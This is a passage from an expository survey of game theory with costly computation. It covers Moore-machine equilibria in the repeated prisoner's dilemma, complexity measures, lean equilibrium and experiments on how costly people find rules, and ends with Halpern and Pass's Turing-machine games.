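Rubinstein and Abreu went back to ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which players choose machines at the start and cannot drop states later. Their results on the structure of the machines apply whenever a player prefers a higher average payoff for a given number of states, and fewer states for a given payoff. This condition covers both lexicographic preferences and a fee per state.

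In equilibrium, both machines have the same number of states. *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* (Hernández and Solan, 2014) explains this by treating the choice of a reply as a decision problem. If player 1's machine has m states, its current state determines how it will respond to any sequence of future moves. Player 2 can therefore choose the best move knowing only that state, which a machine with m states can track. No larger machine can earn more, so player 2 never uses more states than player 1. The same argument with the players exchanged shows that player 1 never uses more states than player 2.

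Each machine therefore also earns the highest payoff available against the other. A player who uses m states against an m-state opponent could get the maximum payoff with a machine of that size, and so would not settle for less. The preference for simplicity doesn't reduce either player's payoff given the opponent's choice of machine, but it rules out outcomes that could be sustained only by threats neither player is willing to maintain.

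**Matching states.** Each machine goes through all its states once before it returns to any of them. It uses some states only in the introductory part and the rest once in every cycle. If one machine returned to a state too early, the opponent could skip the rounds between the two visits and save states without lowering its average payoff. Each state of one machine therefore occurs together with exactly one state of the other.

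**Matching actions.** If a player takes the same action in any two rounds, the opponent's action is also the same in both. Otherwise the player could use one state for both rounds and make the machine's next state depend on the opponent's action. This extends Lemma 3 from consecutive rounds to any two rounds, including those in the introductory part. In the prisoner's dilemma, play therefore stays on one diagonal of the payoff matrix.

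The machine with the Showoff state satisfies all three conditions. Both copies have two states, they are always in the same state, and the outcomes are (D, D) once and (C, C) after that. Players can also sustain other mixtures of these outcomes by beginning with a punishment phase and returning to it after any deviation. Hernández and Solan describe this opening phase as a signal of strength.

The following machine, for example, sustains a cycle of one mutual defection and two mutual cooperations.

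| State | Output | Next state if the other plays C | Next state if the other plays D |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ (initial) | D | p₁ | p₂ |
| p₂ | D | p₁ | c₁ |
| c₁ | C | c₂ | p₁ |
| c₂ | C | p₂ | p₁ |

Two copies of the machine play (D, D) in p₁ and then repeat the cycle p₂, c₁, c₂, which gives each player an average of (0 + 2 + 2)/3 = 4/3. A player who defects whenever the opponent's machine reaches c₁ gets 0, 0 and 3 in turn, for a lower average of 1. Waiting until c₂ to defect gives 0, 0, 2 and 3, for an average of 1.25, which is also below 4/3.

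The player can't use one fewer state either. To repeat D, C, C, a three-state machine would need two states that output C, which leaves only one that outputs D. That state has to lead to C after the opponent plays D, so the machine could never defect twice in a row, but it must do so to get past p₁ and p₂. The extra state p₁ is therefore worth keeping, even though the players visit it only once.

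This cycle gives each player an average payoff of 4/3, the same as the three-round schedule that Lemma 3 ruled out. An equilibrium can therefore produce this average, but only through a different sequence of actions from that schedule.

Rubinstein and Abreu characterise all equilibrium payoffs for symmetric games with two actions per player, under lexicographic preferences and average payoffs. Every equilibrium payoff lies on one of the two diagonals, and players can always attain those on the main diagonal. For the prisoner's dilemma, the three sets of assumptions give the following payoffs, where all mixtures have rational weights.

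| Assumptions | Possible average payoffs |
|---|---|
| Finite machines, no cost for states | Every mixture that gives both players at least 0 |
| Nash equilibrium with lexicographic preferences | Equal payoffs from (0, 0) to (2, 2), and positive payoffs that add up to 2 |
| Semi-perfect equilibrium | (0, 0), and positive payoffs that add up to 2 |

When states have no cost, the equilibrium payoffs fill a quadrilateral with corners at (0, 0), (2⅔, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 2⅔). With lexicographic preferences, the Nash equilibrium payoffs all lie on two crossing lines inside it. The payoffs (2.5, 0.5) from the schedule that favours player 1 are in the quadrilateral but on neither line.

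Rubinstein and Abreu call this change a "striking discontinuity", because a cost too small to outweigh any difference in payoff removes most of the equilibria. However, the result assumes that each player picks a single machine. Hernández and Solan prove that the folk theorem holds again if players can randomise over machines and memory has a small positive cost.

### Institutions that fall into disuse

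Rubinstein compares the dropping of threat states to the way social institutions, organisations and human abilities decline or are easily given up when people don't use them regularly. The comparison fits semi-perfect equilibrium better than Nash equilibrium, because semi-perfect equilibrium requires regular use of a state, while in a Nash equilibrium one use at the beginning is enough to justify it for the rest of the game.

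The model's mechanism is also narrower than the comparison suggests. A neglected skill can fade without anyone deciding to give it up, but a player in the model removes a state on purpose to avoid its complexity cost. The player also takes the opponent's machine as given and, as Chen observes, simplifies without considering whether the simpler machine will tempt others to deviate. A country that hasn't been invaded for a century may keep its army because it expects its neighbours to notice if the army disappears. The model excludes this reason because a player's choice of machine can't influence the opponent's.

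Rubinstein himself called the paper a small step on a very long path and declined to draw final conclusions from it. He found something artificial in describing a person's behaviour as a machine, and used Moore machines because economists had no better-established tool. In 2018 he described the automaton as an abstract account of the mental process by which a player decides what to do, and wrote that economic theory is not meant to predict the future. On that reading, the theorems do not forecast how people will play, and alternating favours and an opening show of strength illustrate two kinds of social arrangement.

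He also notes that semi-perfect equilibrium depends on what would happen if a player replaced a machine, but the game contains no such move. This omission matters because the possibility of replacement rules out cooperation. If players could change machines freely in every round, each would need only a one-state machine for the current round. The complexity would then lie in the rule for choosing the next machine, which the model doesn't count. Semi-perfect equilibrium therefore suits a player who can discard parts of a procedure during the game but can't easily rebuild them, while Nash equilibrium suits one who must keep the original procedure throughout.

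## How the result changes with the measure of complexity and the equilibrium concept

The measure of complexity in Rubinstein and Abreu's model counts every state, even one that exists only as a threat, but not the monitoring of the opponent. Players also drop any state they can spare, whatever the opponent might do in response. Other researchers have changed these assumptions. Some changes eliminate cooperation altogether, and others bring back the grim machines that Rubinstein's preferences rule out.

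### Charging for monitoring

Counting states doesn't distinguish a two-state machine that reacts to the opponent's every move from one that ignores the opponent. In *Repeated games, finite automata, and complexity*, Banks and Sundaram (1990) used a measure that also reflects how much a machine monitors the other player. A simple version counts the states whose successor depends on the opponent's move. Grim has one such state, because its threat state leads back to itself whatever the opponent does. Tit for tat and the Showoff machine have two each.

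If players care first about their average payoff, then about the number of states and last about monitoring, the pair of Showoff machines is no longer an equilibrium. Either player could switch to a two-state machine that defects once and then cooperates forever, whatever the opponent does. This would leave play unchanged and remove the need for that player to monitor. But the opponent could then average 3 by always defecting.

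Every other cooperative equilibrium fails for the same reason. A pair of machines in equilibrium under these preferences must also be in equilibrium when monitoring is free, so each machine goes through all its states once before it returns to any. A player can therefore make each state lead to the next unconditionally, without adding a state or changing the play, so in equilibrium neither machine monitors the other. The best reply to a machine that doesn't monitor is to defect in every round, so the only equilibrium is constant defection.

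The result is the same if players give reducing monitoring priority over reducing the number of states. Play between two finite machines eventually repeats, so a player can always produce the same sequence of actions with a finite machine that ignores the opponent, though this machine may need more states.

### Leaving threats out of the count

Chen instead does not count threats towards complexity. He defines a threat state narrowly, as one that the machine never leaves and whose output holds the other player to the lowest payoff a punisher can impose, which is 0 in the prisoner's dilemma. He calls all other states normal. One of his measures counts normal states, and another counts normal transitions, which are the combinations of a normal state and an opponent's move that lead to a normal state.

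| Machine | States | Normal states | Normal transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always D | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always C | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Grim | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Tit for tat | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Showoff | 2 | 2 | 4 |

A player with a grim machine no longer gains by switching to always C, which has the same number of normal states and one more normal transition. On either of Chen's measures, any machine simpler than grim ends up defecting for ever and averages 0 against a grim opponent. Two grim machines are therefore in equilibrium even under lexicographic preferences, so permanent cooperation is again possible in equilibrium.

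Forgiving machines don't benefit in the same way. Tit for tat's defecting state counts as normal because it can lead back to cooperation. When both players use tit for tat, either one would therefore save a state by switching to grim. These measures favour punishments that never end.

If threat states are not counted towards complexity, the players don't need an opening punishment. When every state counts, the cycle of one mutual defection and two mutual cooperations needs an extra state that the players visit only once. When threat states don't count, three normal states and a threat state are enough, and the players can start the cycle immediately.

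The schedule in which player 1 alternates between C and D while player 2 always cooperates, which gives payoffs of 2.5 and 0.5, still cannot be an equilibrium if players count normal states. Player 2 would merge the two cooperative states that track when player 1 may defect, and player 1 could then defect in every round.

### Lean equilibrium

Chen's other change is to make players more careful about simplifying. A pair of machines is a lean equilibrium if it meets two conditions:

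- it is a Nash equilibrium when only game payoffs count;
- neither player can switch to a less complex machine and leave a pair that is still a Nash equilibrium in this sense.

In a lean equilibrium, a player therefore keeps an unused state if dropping it would give the opponent a reason to deviate.

Two grim machines form a lean equilibrium even if every state counts towards complexity. The only simpler machines are the one-state machines, always D and always C. Always D is not a best reply to grim, and always C would give the opponent a reason to defect. Since the pair would no longer be a Nash equilibrium after either switch, both players keep their threat states.

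The schedule with average payoffs of 2.5 and 0.5 is also a lean equilibrium. Player 2 can't merge the two cooperative states, because player 1 would then defect in every round and average 3. Player 1 also needs a threat state. Without it, player 2 could defect whenever player 1 cooperates and, at worst, have to cooperate in the next round to get player 1 to cooperate again. Even then, player 2's payoffs would alternate between 3 and −1, averaging 1 rather than 0.5.

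Chen proves that lean equilibria exist under mild conditions. If a Nash equilibrium in game payoffs isn't lean, some player can switch to a simpler machine and the result is still a Nash equilibrium. Such switches can be repeated until no player can simplify further, which must happen eventually because a machine with n states can shrink at most n − 1 times. Every Nash equilibrium therefore leads to a lean equilibrium in which no player's machine is more complex than before. The outcome may be different, however. A player who simplifies keeps the same payoff, since the old and new machines are both best replies to the same opponent, but the opponent's payoff can change.

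Every equilibrium under lexicographic preferences is also lean, so the new concept adds outcomes and removes none. When all states count, Chen's examples in the prisoner's dilemma include every pair of positive payoffs, with rational weights, that adds up to less than 2. One such pair is 1.25 and 0.25. The players reach it by repeating a four-round cycle in which player 2 alone defects in the first round, both defect in the second, and player 1 alone defects in the last two. In this equilibrium the machines punish deviations with states from the cycle, without a separate threat state.

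Lean equilibrium allows for a country that keeps an unused army because its neighbours would notice if the army disappeared. But Chen's definition includes no process by which the neighbours would find out. The players still choose their machines simultaneously, and their caution comes from the definition of equilibrium rather than from their payoffs. Chen suggests also studying more cautious players, who simplify only if they would not lose when the others simplify in turn.

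### Inferring machines from play

Chen proves that if players count normal transitions and both earn more than their punishment payoff, an outsider who watches a lean equilibrium can work out the structure of both machines from the actions alone.

The proof shows that each normal state has exactly one transition to another normal state or back to itself, and that every other move by the opponent leads to a threat state. It also shows that the machine is in the same state in two rounds exactly when play from those rounds onward is the same. An observer can therefore reconstruct a machine as follows:

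1. Group together all rounds from which the future sequence of actions is the same.
2. Give the machine one normal state for each group, with the action the player takes in those rounds as its output.
3. Draw a transition from each state to the state for the following round, labelled with the move the opponent actually makes.
4. Send every other move to a threat state.

Suppose both players defect (D) once, cooperate (C) twice and repeat this forever. Play then has three different continuations, each repeated without end: D, C, C; C, C, D; and C, D, C. Each machine therefore has three normal states in a loop, and any unexpected move ends the cooperation permanently. The observer learns this even though neither player ever deviates.

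Without a complexity cost, the observer couldn't draw this conclusion. Players could add redundant states, or respond to deviations in many different ways, without changing what the observer sees. In this model, cost minimisation makes a machine easier to identify because it removes the parts that don't affect observed play.

The observer also has to know which complexity cost the players bear, because the same play can rest on different threats. Suppose the players take turns defecting while the other cooperates. If they count all states, each can use the two-state machine that defects until the opponent cooperates, so an opponent who fails to cooperate when it is their turn can resume the alternation later. If they count normal transitions, the same failure leads to permanent defection.

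A finite record of play isn't enough to identify the machines either. A hundred rounds of mutual cooperation could come from grim machines with one normal state or from machines with 101 normal states that are about to defect once and start again. Both are equilibria under Chen's measure. His theorem assumes the observer knows the whole infinite sequence.

People find it hard to infer even small machines. In *On the complexity of forming mental models*, Kendall and Oprea (2024) showed participants data from simple automata, tested whether they had worked out the rule, and asked them to describe it in words. The table gives the results for three two-state automata.

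| Transitions | Share who worked out the rule | Share who described it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76% | 69% |
| 3 | 35% | 20% |
| 4 | 64% | 56% |

The number of states can't explain these differences, and the automaton with the most transitions was not the hardest. A low score on Chen's measure helps an observer who knows the theory and can apply it to a complete record, but it doesn't guarantee that the automaton will be clear to someone who has only seen examples.

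### Keeping the machine hidden

Hernández and Solan's folk theorem depends on machines that the opponent can't identify. It needs both a cost per state that goes to zero and randomisation over machines. With a small cost alone, players must pick a single machine, and the equilibrium payoffs are still those that Rubinstein and Abreu found. Randomisation alone adds equilibrium payoffs in at least one game with three actions per player, but Hernández and Solan don't know the full set in that case.

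Hernández and Solan's equilibrium has three phases. The players begin by punishing each other, then go through a long sequence of prearranged moves called the babbling phase, and finally repeat a cycle that gives them approximately the payoffs they want.

The opening phase keeps the punishment states in use, as in Rubinstein and Abreu's construction. To save states in the final phase, each machine reuses some from the babbling phase. A reused state must accept two different moves from the opponent, one for each phase, so an opponent who knew which states these were could always choose the more profitable move. Each player therefore decides at random which states to reuse.

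An opponent with a large enough machine could discover the reused states by trial and error. Suppose this takes 10,000 extra states and raises the average payoff by 0.2. A player with lexicographic preferences would do it, because any gain in payoff outweighs any number of states, but a player whose cost per state is above 0.00002 would not. A high enough cost per state therefore protects the agreement by deterring players from investigating the other machine.

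Rubinstein and Abreu pointed out that randomising is itself a complex operation, which players with limited computing power might prefer to avoid. Hernández and Solan answer with the example of an employer who trains a salesperson. The employer can think at length about which training to provide, while the salesperson only has to follow it. The salesperson also meets buyers from different firms who have been trained differently, and so faces a mixture of machines even if no firm randomises.

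### Duplicate actions and discounting

An opening punishment doesn't change a player's long-run average payoff, but it lowers the payoff under discounting, where players value later rounds less. Suppose the payoff in round t has weight (1 − δ)δᵗ⁻¹, where δ is between 0 and 1. When two Showoff machines play each other, each earns 0 in the first round and 2 in every later round, for a weighted total of 2δ. If δ is 0.9, each gets 1.8, compared with a long-run average of 2.

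The pair is still an equilibrium if δ is above 1/2. In the Cooperative state, a player who keeps cooperating gets 2. One who defects gets 3 once and then must repeat the opening, for a total of 3(1 − δ) + 2δ², which is less than 2 when δ is between 1/2 and 1. Always defecting from the start earns 3δ/(1 + δ), which is below 2δ for the same values of δ. Impatient players can't sustain this equilibrium because the gain from defecting comes before the punishment.

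Piccione (1992), in *Finite automata equilibria with discounting*, found that the restrictions on payoffs also depend on whether the players have several actions with the same effect. If each action in the one-round game has a duplicate, the folk theorem holds in full when complexity costs are minimal.

The reason is easiest to see with average payoffs, where Rubinstein and Abreu's rule of matching actions confines play to a diagonal of the payoff table. Now suppose each player has two ways to cooperate, C and C′, and two ways to defect, D and D′, with no difference in payoff between them. The players can then pair their actions like this:

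| Player 1 | Player 2 | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| C | C | 2, 2 |
| C′ | D | −1, 3 |
| D | C′ | 3, −1 |
| D′ | D′ | 0, 0 |

Each action is paired with one action of the other player, but the pairs now cover all four outcomes of the original game. Player 2 can alternate between C and C′, so a schedule in which player 2 always cooperates and player 1 defects every other round becomes possible. Player 2 no longer takes the same action in rounds that require different responses, so merging two states saves nothing.

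The payoff restrictions look fragile because players can use two actions with the same payoffs to mark their place in a schedule. Economists usually treat such actions as one. In many real situations, people can do the same thing in slightly different ways, such as paying in coins or in notes, and the difference can serve as a marker if the other player can see it.

### Populations of machines

Machines can also spread without anyone choosing them, if those that do better become more common. Binmore and Samuelson (1992) applied this idea to machine games in *Evolutionary stability in repeated games played by finite automata*. Strict evolutionary stability requires a machine used by almost everyone to do better than any different machine used by a small group of newcomers. Three cases from the prisoner's dilemma illustrate this when machines are ranked by average payoff and ties go to the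 machine with fewer states.

- **Always D.** Newcomers with grim machines average 0 against the defectors and 2 against each other, so they do better than the defectors and spread.
- **Grim.** Newcomers that always cooperate earn the same and have one state fewer. Once enough of them have entered, machines that always defect can exploit them.
- **Showoff.** Both one-state machines earn less against the population than Showoff machines earn against each other, so neither can spread.

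But even the Showoff machine isn't stable in the strict sense. The machine that defects once and then cooperates forever earns 2 against it and also has two states, so it can become more common by chance. Constant defectors can then average 3 against this newcomer. The Showoff machine is stable only under a weaker definition that allows newcomers who do equally well. With an extra penalty for monitoring, the newcomers would have an advantage.

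A 1996 simulation used a genetic algorithm, which lets successful candidates reproduce with random variation, to evolve a population of finite automata playing a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. The automata defected often at first and later came to cooperate. Cooperation broke down when the simulation penalised automata for their size, but survived when the penalty increased with how often an automaton changed state.

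A size penalty favours automata without unused threats, as in Rubinstein's model. A penalty for changing state doesn't affect a grim automaton while both sides cooperate, because it stays in its first state. In the simulation, cooperation therefore depended on whether the penalty applied to an automaton's size or to its state changes. The simulation alone can't show which kind of penalty real decision makers face.

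### What people find costly

Oprea (2020), in *What Makes a Rule Complex?*, measured these costs in people. He gave participants rules such as "choose x until you see a, then switch to y", showed them random letters and asked them to type the correct responses. After they had followed several rules, he found out how much they would pay to avoid each one in future. The rules varied in their number of states and transitions, so he could estimate the cost of each feature.

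In Oprea's experiment, each additional state made a rule more costly to follow, and each additional transition added about half as much cost. Grim needs two states, while a version of tit for tat that defects only after three defections by the other player needs four. People were willing to pay twice as much to avoid the four-state rule as to avoid grim, and they took three times as long to carry it out. Oprea notes that in experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, people also use rules like this one less often than rules like grim.

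The estimates support Banks and Sundaram's decision to count transitions as well as states, and give some support to Chen's treatment of threats. Rules that end in a state they never leave had lower complexity costs than comparable rules, and the difference was about as large as the effect of removing a state. But part of that difference may arise because the rule no longer requires attention once a person reaches the final state, whereas a player whose threat is never triggered has to keep watching the opponent.

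Oprea's results are harder to reconcile with the assumption that players always find the smallest machine. Oprea gave people rules with redundant states, which they could have merged without changing any response, and found that these rules cost them as much as if the extra states had been necessary. A smaller rule with the same behaviour would have saved them effort, but they either did not find it or did not use it.

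People simplified some rules in a way that the automaton model doesn't allow. The tolerant version of tit for tat needs four states as a finite automaton, but a person can follow it by remembering one number, the count of defections so far. Participants found rules they could follow by counting much less costly than other rules with the same number of states. The number of states in the smallest automaton can therefore overstate how complex a rule is for a person.

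Costs were also related to independent measures of cognitive ability. They fell as people practised a rule, but even a superficial change to the rule undid much of the benefit. Following a rule mentally was more costly than carrying it out through a series of actions. The length of a rule's description in words had no significant effect. About 16% of answers were at the lowest amount participants could offer, but correcting for this limit statistically gave similar estimates.

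Oprea's participants had to follow the rules they were given, so the experiment measured how much they disliked a rule, not which rule they would choose. Banovetz and Oprea (2023), in *Complexity and Procedural Choice*, let people devise their own rules. In each round, participants chose between two options. Whichever option they tried first always paid 0.65. The other paid a fixed amount, equally likely to be 0, 0.65 or 1, which participants could learn only by trying it. The game could end after any round.

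Trying the second arm once pays 0.55 on average, 0.10 less than staying with the first. But one time in three, the second arm turns out to pay 0.35 more than the first in every later round. So unless the game is likely to end very soon, the best procedure is to try the second arm immediately and return to the first only if the second pays 0. Banovetz and Oprea compare this procedure with several simpler ones.

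| Procedure | States | Earns the maximum? |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the first arm at random, try the other, return if it pays 0 | 4 | Yes |
| Always start with the same arm, try the other, return if it pays 0 | 3 | Yes |
| Try the other arm, but randomise after some results | 2 | No |
| Pick an arm at random and stay with it | 2 | No |
| Always use the same arm | 1 | No |
| Choose at random in every round | 1 | No |

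In the main condition, participants had to remember their past choices and the payoffs. The experimenters changed the keys and the screen layout so that these could not serve as reminders. Fewer than half of the participants behaved optimally in the typical task. In another condition with the same payoffs and risks, a computer kept track of past choices and payoffs, and the share rose to as much as 90%.

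The choice between the first two procedures comes closest to testing whether people prefer smaller machines when payoffs are equal. Both earn the maximum, but a person who always starts with the same arm has less to remember. Almost all of the participants who behaved optimally without the computer's help used the three-state version. With its help, most used the four-state version. People thus tended to save a state only when states were hard to track. However, the two procedures are not behaviourally equivalent, since only one randomises the first choice.

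Banovetz and Oprea also tested whether the task was too difficult. They added a distracting second task, which doubled the time participants took to decide but had no systematic effect on the procedures participants used. Participants who started with the computer's help and then lost it were five times as likely to move to simpler procedures as those who kept it throughout.

In one experiment, people who received a rule with redundant states did not remove them, but in the other, people who made up their own rule often avoided unnecessary states from the start. This may be because improving an existing procedure takes effort that designing a new one does not, much like the switching costs that Halpern and Pass consider, though neither experiment tested this directly.

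Neither experiment included an opponent, so they can't show whether people drop threats that they never have to carry out. Banovetz and Oprea cite a 2014 study by Jones that comes closer. Jones found that people cooperated less often in repeated prisoner's dilemmas where cooperation requires an automaton with more states than in simpler ones. Banovetz and Oprea regard this as indirect evidence of an aversion to states, because the experiment did not identify the procedures people used.

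## Turing machines that pay for each computation

If the cost of a finite automaton is its number of states, a player knows the cost before play begins, because it doesn't depend on what the opponent does. But a program's running time depends on its input. A program that looks for a factor by trying 2, 3, 4 and so on stops at 3 if the input is 15, but has to try every number up to the square root if the input is a large prime. To cover such costs, Halpern and Pass let players choose Turing machines and made the cost depend on both the machine and its input.

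### Bayesian machine games

In a Bayesian game, each player has some private information, called a type, and chooses an action in the light of it. In a Bayesian machine game, the player chooses a machine that reads the type and outputs the action. Halpern and Pass define such a game by the following parts:

- a set of players and a set of machines they may choose from;
- a set of possible types, written as strings of bits, and a probability distribution over them that all players know;
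- a complexity function 𝒞ᵢ for each player, which assigns a whole number to a machine M, a type t and the random bits r that M reads;
- a utility function uᵢ for each player, which depends on everyone's types, actions and complexities.

In the simplest case, a player's utility is the payoff from the actions minus a cost based on the player's own complexity. Writing vᵢ for that payoff, player i's expected utility is

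Uᵢ = E[vᵢ(t, a) − 𝒞ᵢ(Mᵢ, tᵢ; rᵢ)],

where the average is over all types and coin tosses. The general form also covers races such as the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, where a contestant who thinks for longer is more likely to be right but may lose the chance to answer.

Because players choose before they learn their types, a single machine has to handle every type.

### The best machine overall and the best for one input

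In the primality game, a player either says whether a number is prime or passes. A correct answer pays 2, a wrong answer pays −1000 and passing pays 1. Halpern and Pass charge 2 for any machine that does more than give a fixed answer, including one that tests for primality, so the best choice is to pass.

A machine that always gives the same answer is charged nothing for computation, but it may be wrong. About one in 35 odd numbers with 100 binary digits is prime, so a machine that always answers "composite" has an average payoff of about −27. But if the number is prime, a machine that always answers "prime" earns more than one that passes.

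Without computation costs, a strategy that is best on average is also best for every type that has a positive probability, because otherwise the player could improve it by changing the action for one type alone. In a machine game, the new machine first has to recognise that type, which takes time whichever number it receives. For example, a machine that answers "prime" for one stored prime and otherwise passes gains 1 on only one number out of more than 10²⁹, while the extra computation lowers its payoff by 2 on every number.

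The comparison also assumes that the player knows whether the number is prime. A player who thinks it is prime with probability q should say that it is only if 2q − 1000(1 − q) is greater than 1, which requires q to be above 1001/1002. Halpern and Pass represent this uncertainty by treating the number's primality as a random event, although it is actually fixed.

The result depends on the rule that one machine must handle all types. In a 2011 summary of their framework, Halpern and Pass instead let a strategy assign a different machine to each type. Taken literally, that definition lets the player assign a machine that always answers "prime" to every prime and one that always answers "composite" to every other number, and so earn 2 every time. Testing whether a number is prime would then be part of choosing the strategy, for which the model deducts nothing from the payoff.

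Randomisation can help a player in this game. Suppose machines cost nothing up to some time limit and 2 beyond it, and only a randomised primality test finishes within the limit. If the test is wrong with probability e, the player's expected payoff from using it is 2 − 1002e, which is more than the 1 from passing if e is below 1/1002. The randomised machine is then strictly better than every deterministic one. That can't happen when computation is free, because the expected payoff from a random choice is an average of the payoffs from the actions it might select, and at least one of these is no lower than the average.

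### Rock-paper-scissors without an equilibrium

Charging for randomisation can leave a game with no equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. In ordinary game theory, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability 1/3. Halpern and Pass charge 1 for a machine that always makes the same move and 2 for one that randomises.

If both players randomise equally over the three moves, each averages 0 in the game and nets −2 after the complexity cost. Either could switch to always playing rock, which also averages 0 against a random opponent but nets −1. Any other random strategy can be improved on in the same way, because its game payoff is an average over fixed moves, and the best of these does at least as well with a complexity cost that is 1 lower. Neither player can therefore randomise in equilibrium. Two fixed moves aren't an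 equilibrium either, because a player who isn't winning can switch to the winning move with no increase in complexity cost.

Halpern and Pass (2019), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games*, point out that any positive surcharge ε for randomising leaves this game without an exact equilibrium. However, when both players randomise equally, neither can gain more than ε by switching, so their strategies still form an ε-equilibrium. If ε is 0.01, ordinary game theory's answer remains almost right. If a deterministic strategy costs 1 and a randomising one costs 2, a player can gain 1 by switching, as much as the prize for winning, and the approximate equilibrium is of little use to the players.

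A game can also lack an equilibrium when randomisation carries no special charge. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors, computation is free for the first 10,000 steps and costly afterwards, and machines randomise by tossing a fair coin. After T tosses, every outcome has a probability of the form m/2ᵀ, which never equals 1/3. A machine can toss twice, play rock on two heads, paper on heads then tails and scissors on tails then heads, and start again on two tails. This gives each move a probability of exactly 1/3 only if the number of tosses is unlimited, so the machine sometimes exceeds the free steps, while a machine that always plays the same move never does.

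The approximation is extremely close. If a machine plays rock after 10,000 tails in a row, an opponent who always plays paper gains only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ on average. Halpern and Pass argue that such approximate equilibria can still guide players when no exact one exists.

They also connect the example with people's difficulty in producing random sequences, and note that rock-paper-scissors champions clearly don't choose their moves uniformly. The model gives a reason for this, but because the game has no equilibrium in the model, it doesn't predict what the champions will do instead.

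### When randomisation is free

Halpern and Pass prove that a Nash equilibrium exists under these assumptions:

- there are finitely many types;
- the players start with a finite set of deterministic machines, and may also use any machine that tosses coins to choose one of them and then runs it;
- the coin tosses are free, so a player pays only for the machine that the tosses select;
- a Turing machine can calculate the probabilities and utilities in the game to any desired accuracy.

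The proof has three steps.

1. Treat each deterministic machine as an action in an ordinary game, with its expected utility, including complexity costs, as the payoff. This game is finite, so by Nash's theorem it has an equilibrium in which players may randomise.
2. Show that some equilibrium uses probabilities that a Turing machine can calculate. The conditions for equilibrium are a finite list of polynomial inequalities. By a theorem of Tarski and Seidenberg, if such a list has calculable coefficients and a solution in the real numbers, it also has a solution in calculable numbers.
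3. Build a machine that randomises with these probabilities. It divides the line from 0 to 1 into one interval per action, with lengths equal to the probabilities, and tosses coins to generate the binary digits of a random point until it is clear which interval contains the point.

For three equally likely moves, the digits 00 place the point below 1/4, in the first third. The digits 01 place it between 1/4 and 1/2, which could be in the first or second third, so the machine has to toss again. It finishes with probability 1, but no fixed number of tosses is always enough, so the theorem needs unlimited free tosses. If only polynomial-time randomisation is free, Halpern and Pass can still guarantee an ε-equilibrium for every positive ε.

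They also defend free randomisation using Robert Aumann's interpretation of equilibrium, in which the probabilities are what the other players believe about a player's choice. Each player then runs a deterministic machine and incurs no cost for randomising.

### Costs attached to strategies

Ben-Sasson, Kalai and Kalai, in *An Approach to Bounded Rationality*, use a simpler model in which each strategy has a fixed cost, whatever the opponent does. The cost of a random choice is the average cost of the strategies it might select, so randomising adds no cost. Subtracting the costs from the payoffs gives another finite game, so Nash's theorem applies directly.

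Rock-paper-scissors still has an equilibrium when one move costs more than the others. Suppose rock costs both players 0.3 and the other moves are free. In equilibrium, each player still chooses rock with probability 1/3, but chooses scissors with probability 0.43 and paper with probability 0.23. Every move then has an expected payoff of −0.1 after costs, because the opponent plays scissors more often, which rock beats, and this compensates for rock's extra cost.

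Ben-Sasson and colleagues give the example of two people preparing for a computer chess match with a $100,000 prize. Each can buy program A for $10,000 or program B for $50,000. White wins 55% of games if both use A, 51% if both use B, 93% if only White uses B, and 13% if only Black uses B. The expected earnings after costs, in thousands of dollars, are as follows, with White's first.

| | Black buys A | Black buys B |
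|---|---|---|
| **White buys A** | 45, 35 | 3, 37 |
| **White buys B** | 43, −3 | 1, −1 |

Program B raises White's chance of winning by 38 percentage points whichever program Black has. This is worth $38,000, but B costs $40,000 more than A, so White buys A. Black gains 42 points from B, worth $42,000, and so buys it. Black therefore wins 87% of the time, even though both players face the same prices and White has the advantage when both use the same program.

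Without costs, the chess match is a constant-sum game, because one player's gain is the other's loss. Adding costs changes this, but Ben-Sasson and colleagues show that the game keeps several convenient properties of constant-sum games. They imagine that each player pays the cost of their strategy to the opponent. This makes the game constant-sum again, and it doesn't change either player's incentive to switch strategies, because neither controls what the opponent pays. Therefore, any equilibrium strategy for White forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for Black, and players who repeatedly choose the best reply to the opponent's past choices approach an equilibrium.

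When players rent a computer by the hour, what each one pays depends partly on the opponent's program, because that program affects how long the game lasts. A fixed cost per strategy cannot represent this, but Halpern and Pass do by letting machines exchange messages and making each machine's complexity depend on the messages it reads.

### Tit for tat when memory is costly

Halpern and Pass use a charge for memory to explain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. Their payoffs differ from Rubinstein's:

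| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 3, 3 | −5, 5 |
| **D** | 5, −5 | −3, −3 |

The game lasts N rounds, and a payoff in round m has weight δᵐ. Before each round, a machine receives the opponent's previous move as input. A machine that uses memory has a complexity cost of at least α, and one without memory has none. Both players choosing tit for tat is an equilibrium if N is greater than 2, δ is between 0.5 and 1, and α is at least 2δᴺ.

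The best way to exploit tit for tat is to cooperate until the last round and then defect. This earns 5 rather than 3 in round N, a discounted gain of 2δᴺ. But the machine needs memory to track the round number, and that memory costs at least α. If α is at least 2δᴺ, the gain doesn't exceed the cost.

Defecting in an earlier round k is a bad idea even if there is no penalty for using memory. The player gains 2δᵏ immediately but loses at least 6δᵏ⁺¹ from the opponent's defection in the next round. The loss is greater than the gain whenever δ is above 1/3.

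A machine without memory could also defect at random, and would gain if its first defection came in the last round. But it can't distinguish that round from an earlier one in which the opponent has just cooperated, so it is at least as likely to defect too soon. Halpern and Pass show that defecting at random loses on average if δ is above 0.5. N must be greater than 2 because, with only two rounds, a machine could recognise the last one without memory, since it receives no input in the first round and C in the second.

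The charge needed for cooperation falls quickly as the game gets longer. With δ = 0.9, it is about 0.24 for 20 rounds and 0.01 for 50. Two players who cooperate for 20 rounds earn about 23.7 each, so the charge needed is about 1% of that. Neyman's bounds on the size of automata also make cooperation possible in a finite game, but Halpern and Pass don't find the large automata in those equilibria a convincing explanation of why people cooperate.

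Using memory needs to lower only one player's payoff. If the other player can use memory without this penalty, that player plays tit for tat until the last round and then defects, while the first player still does best with tit for tat.

In Halpern and Pass's model, tit for tat has no complexity cost because the machine can read the opponent's last move and copy it. A Moore machine needs a second state to remember that move, so in Rubinstein's model a player would switch from tit for tat to the one-state machine that always cooperates. In Halpern and Pass's model, always cooperating has the same complexity cost as tit for tat, so neither player has a reason to give up the threat of retaliation.

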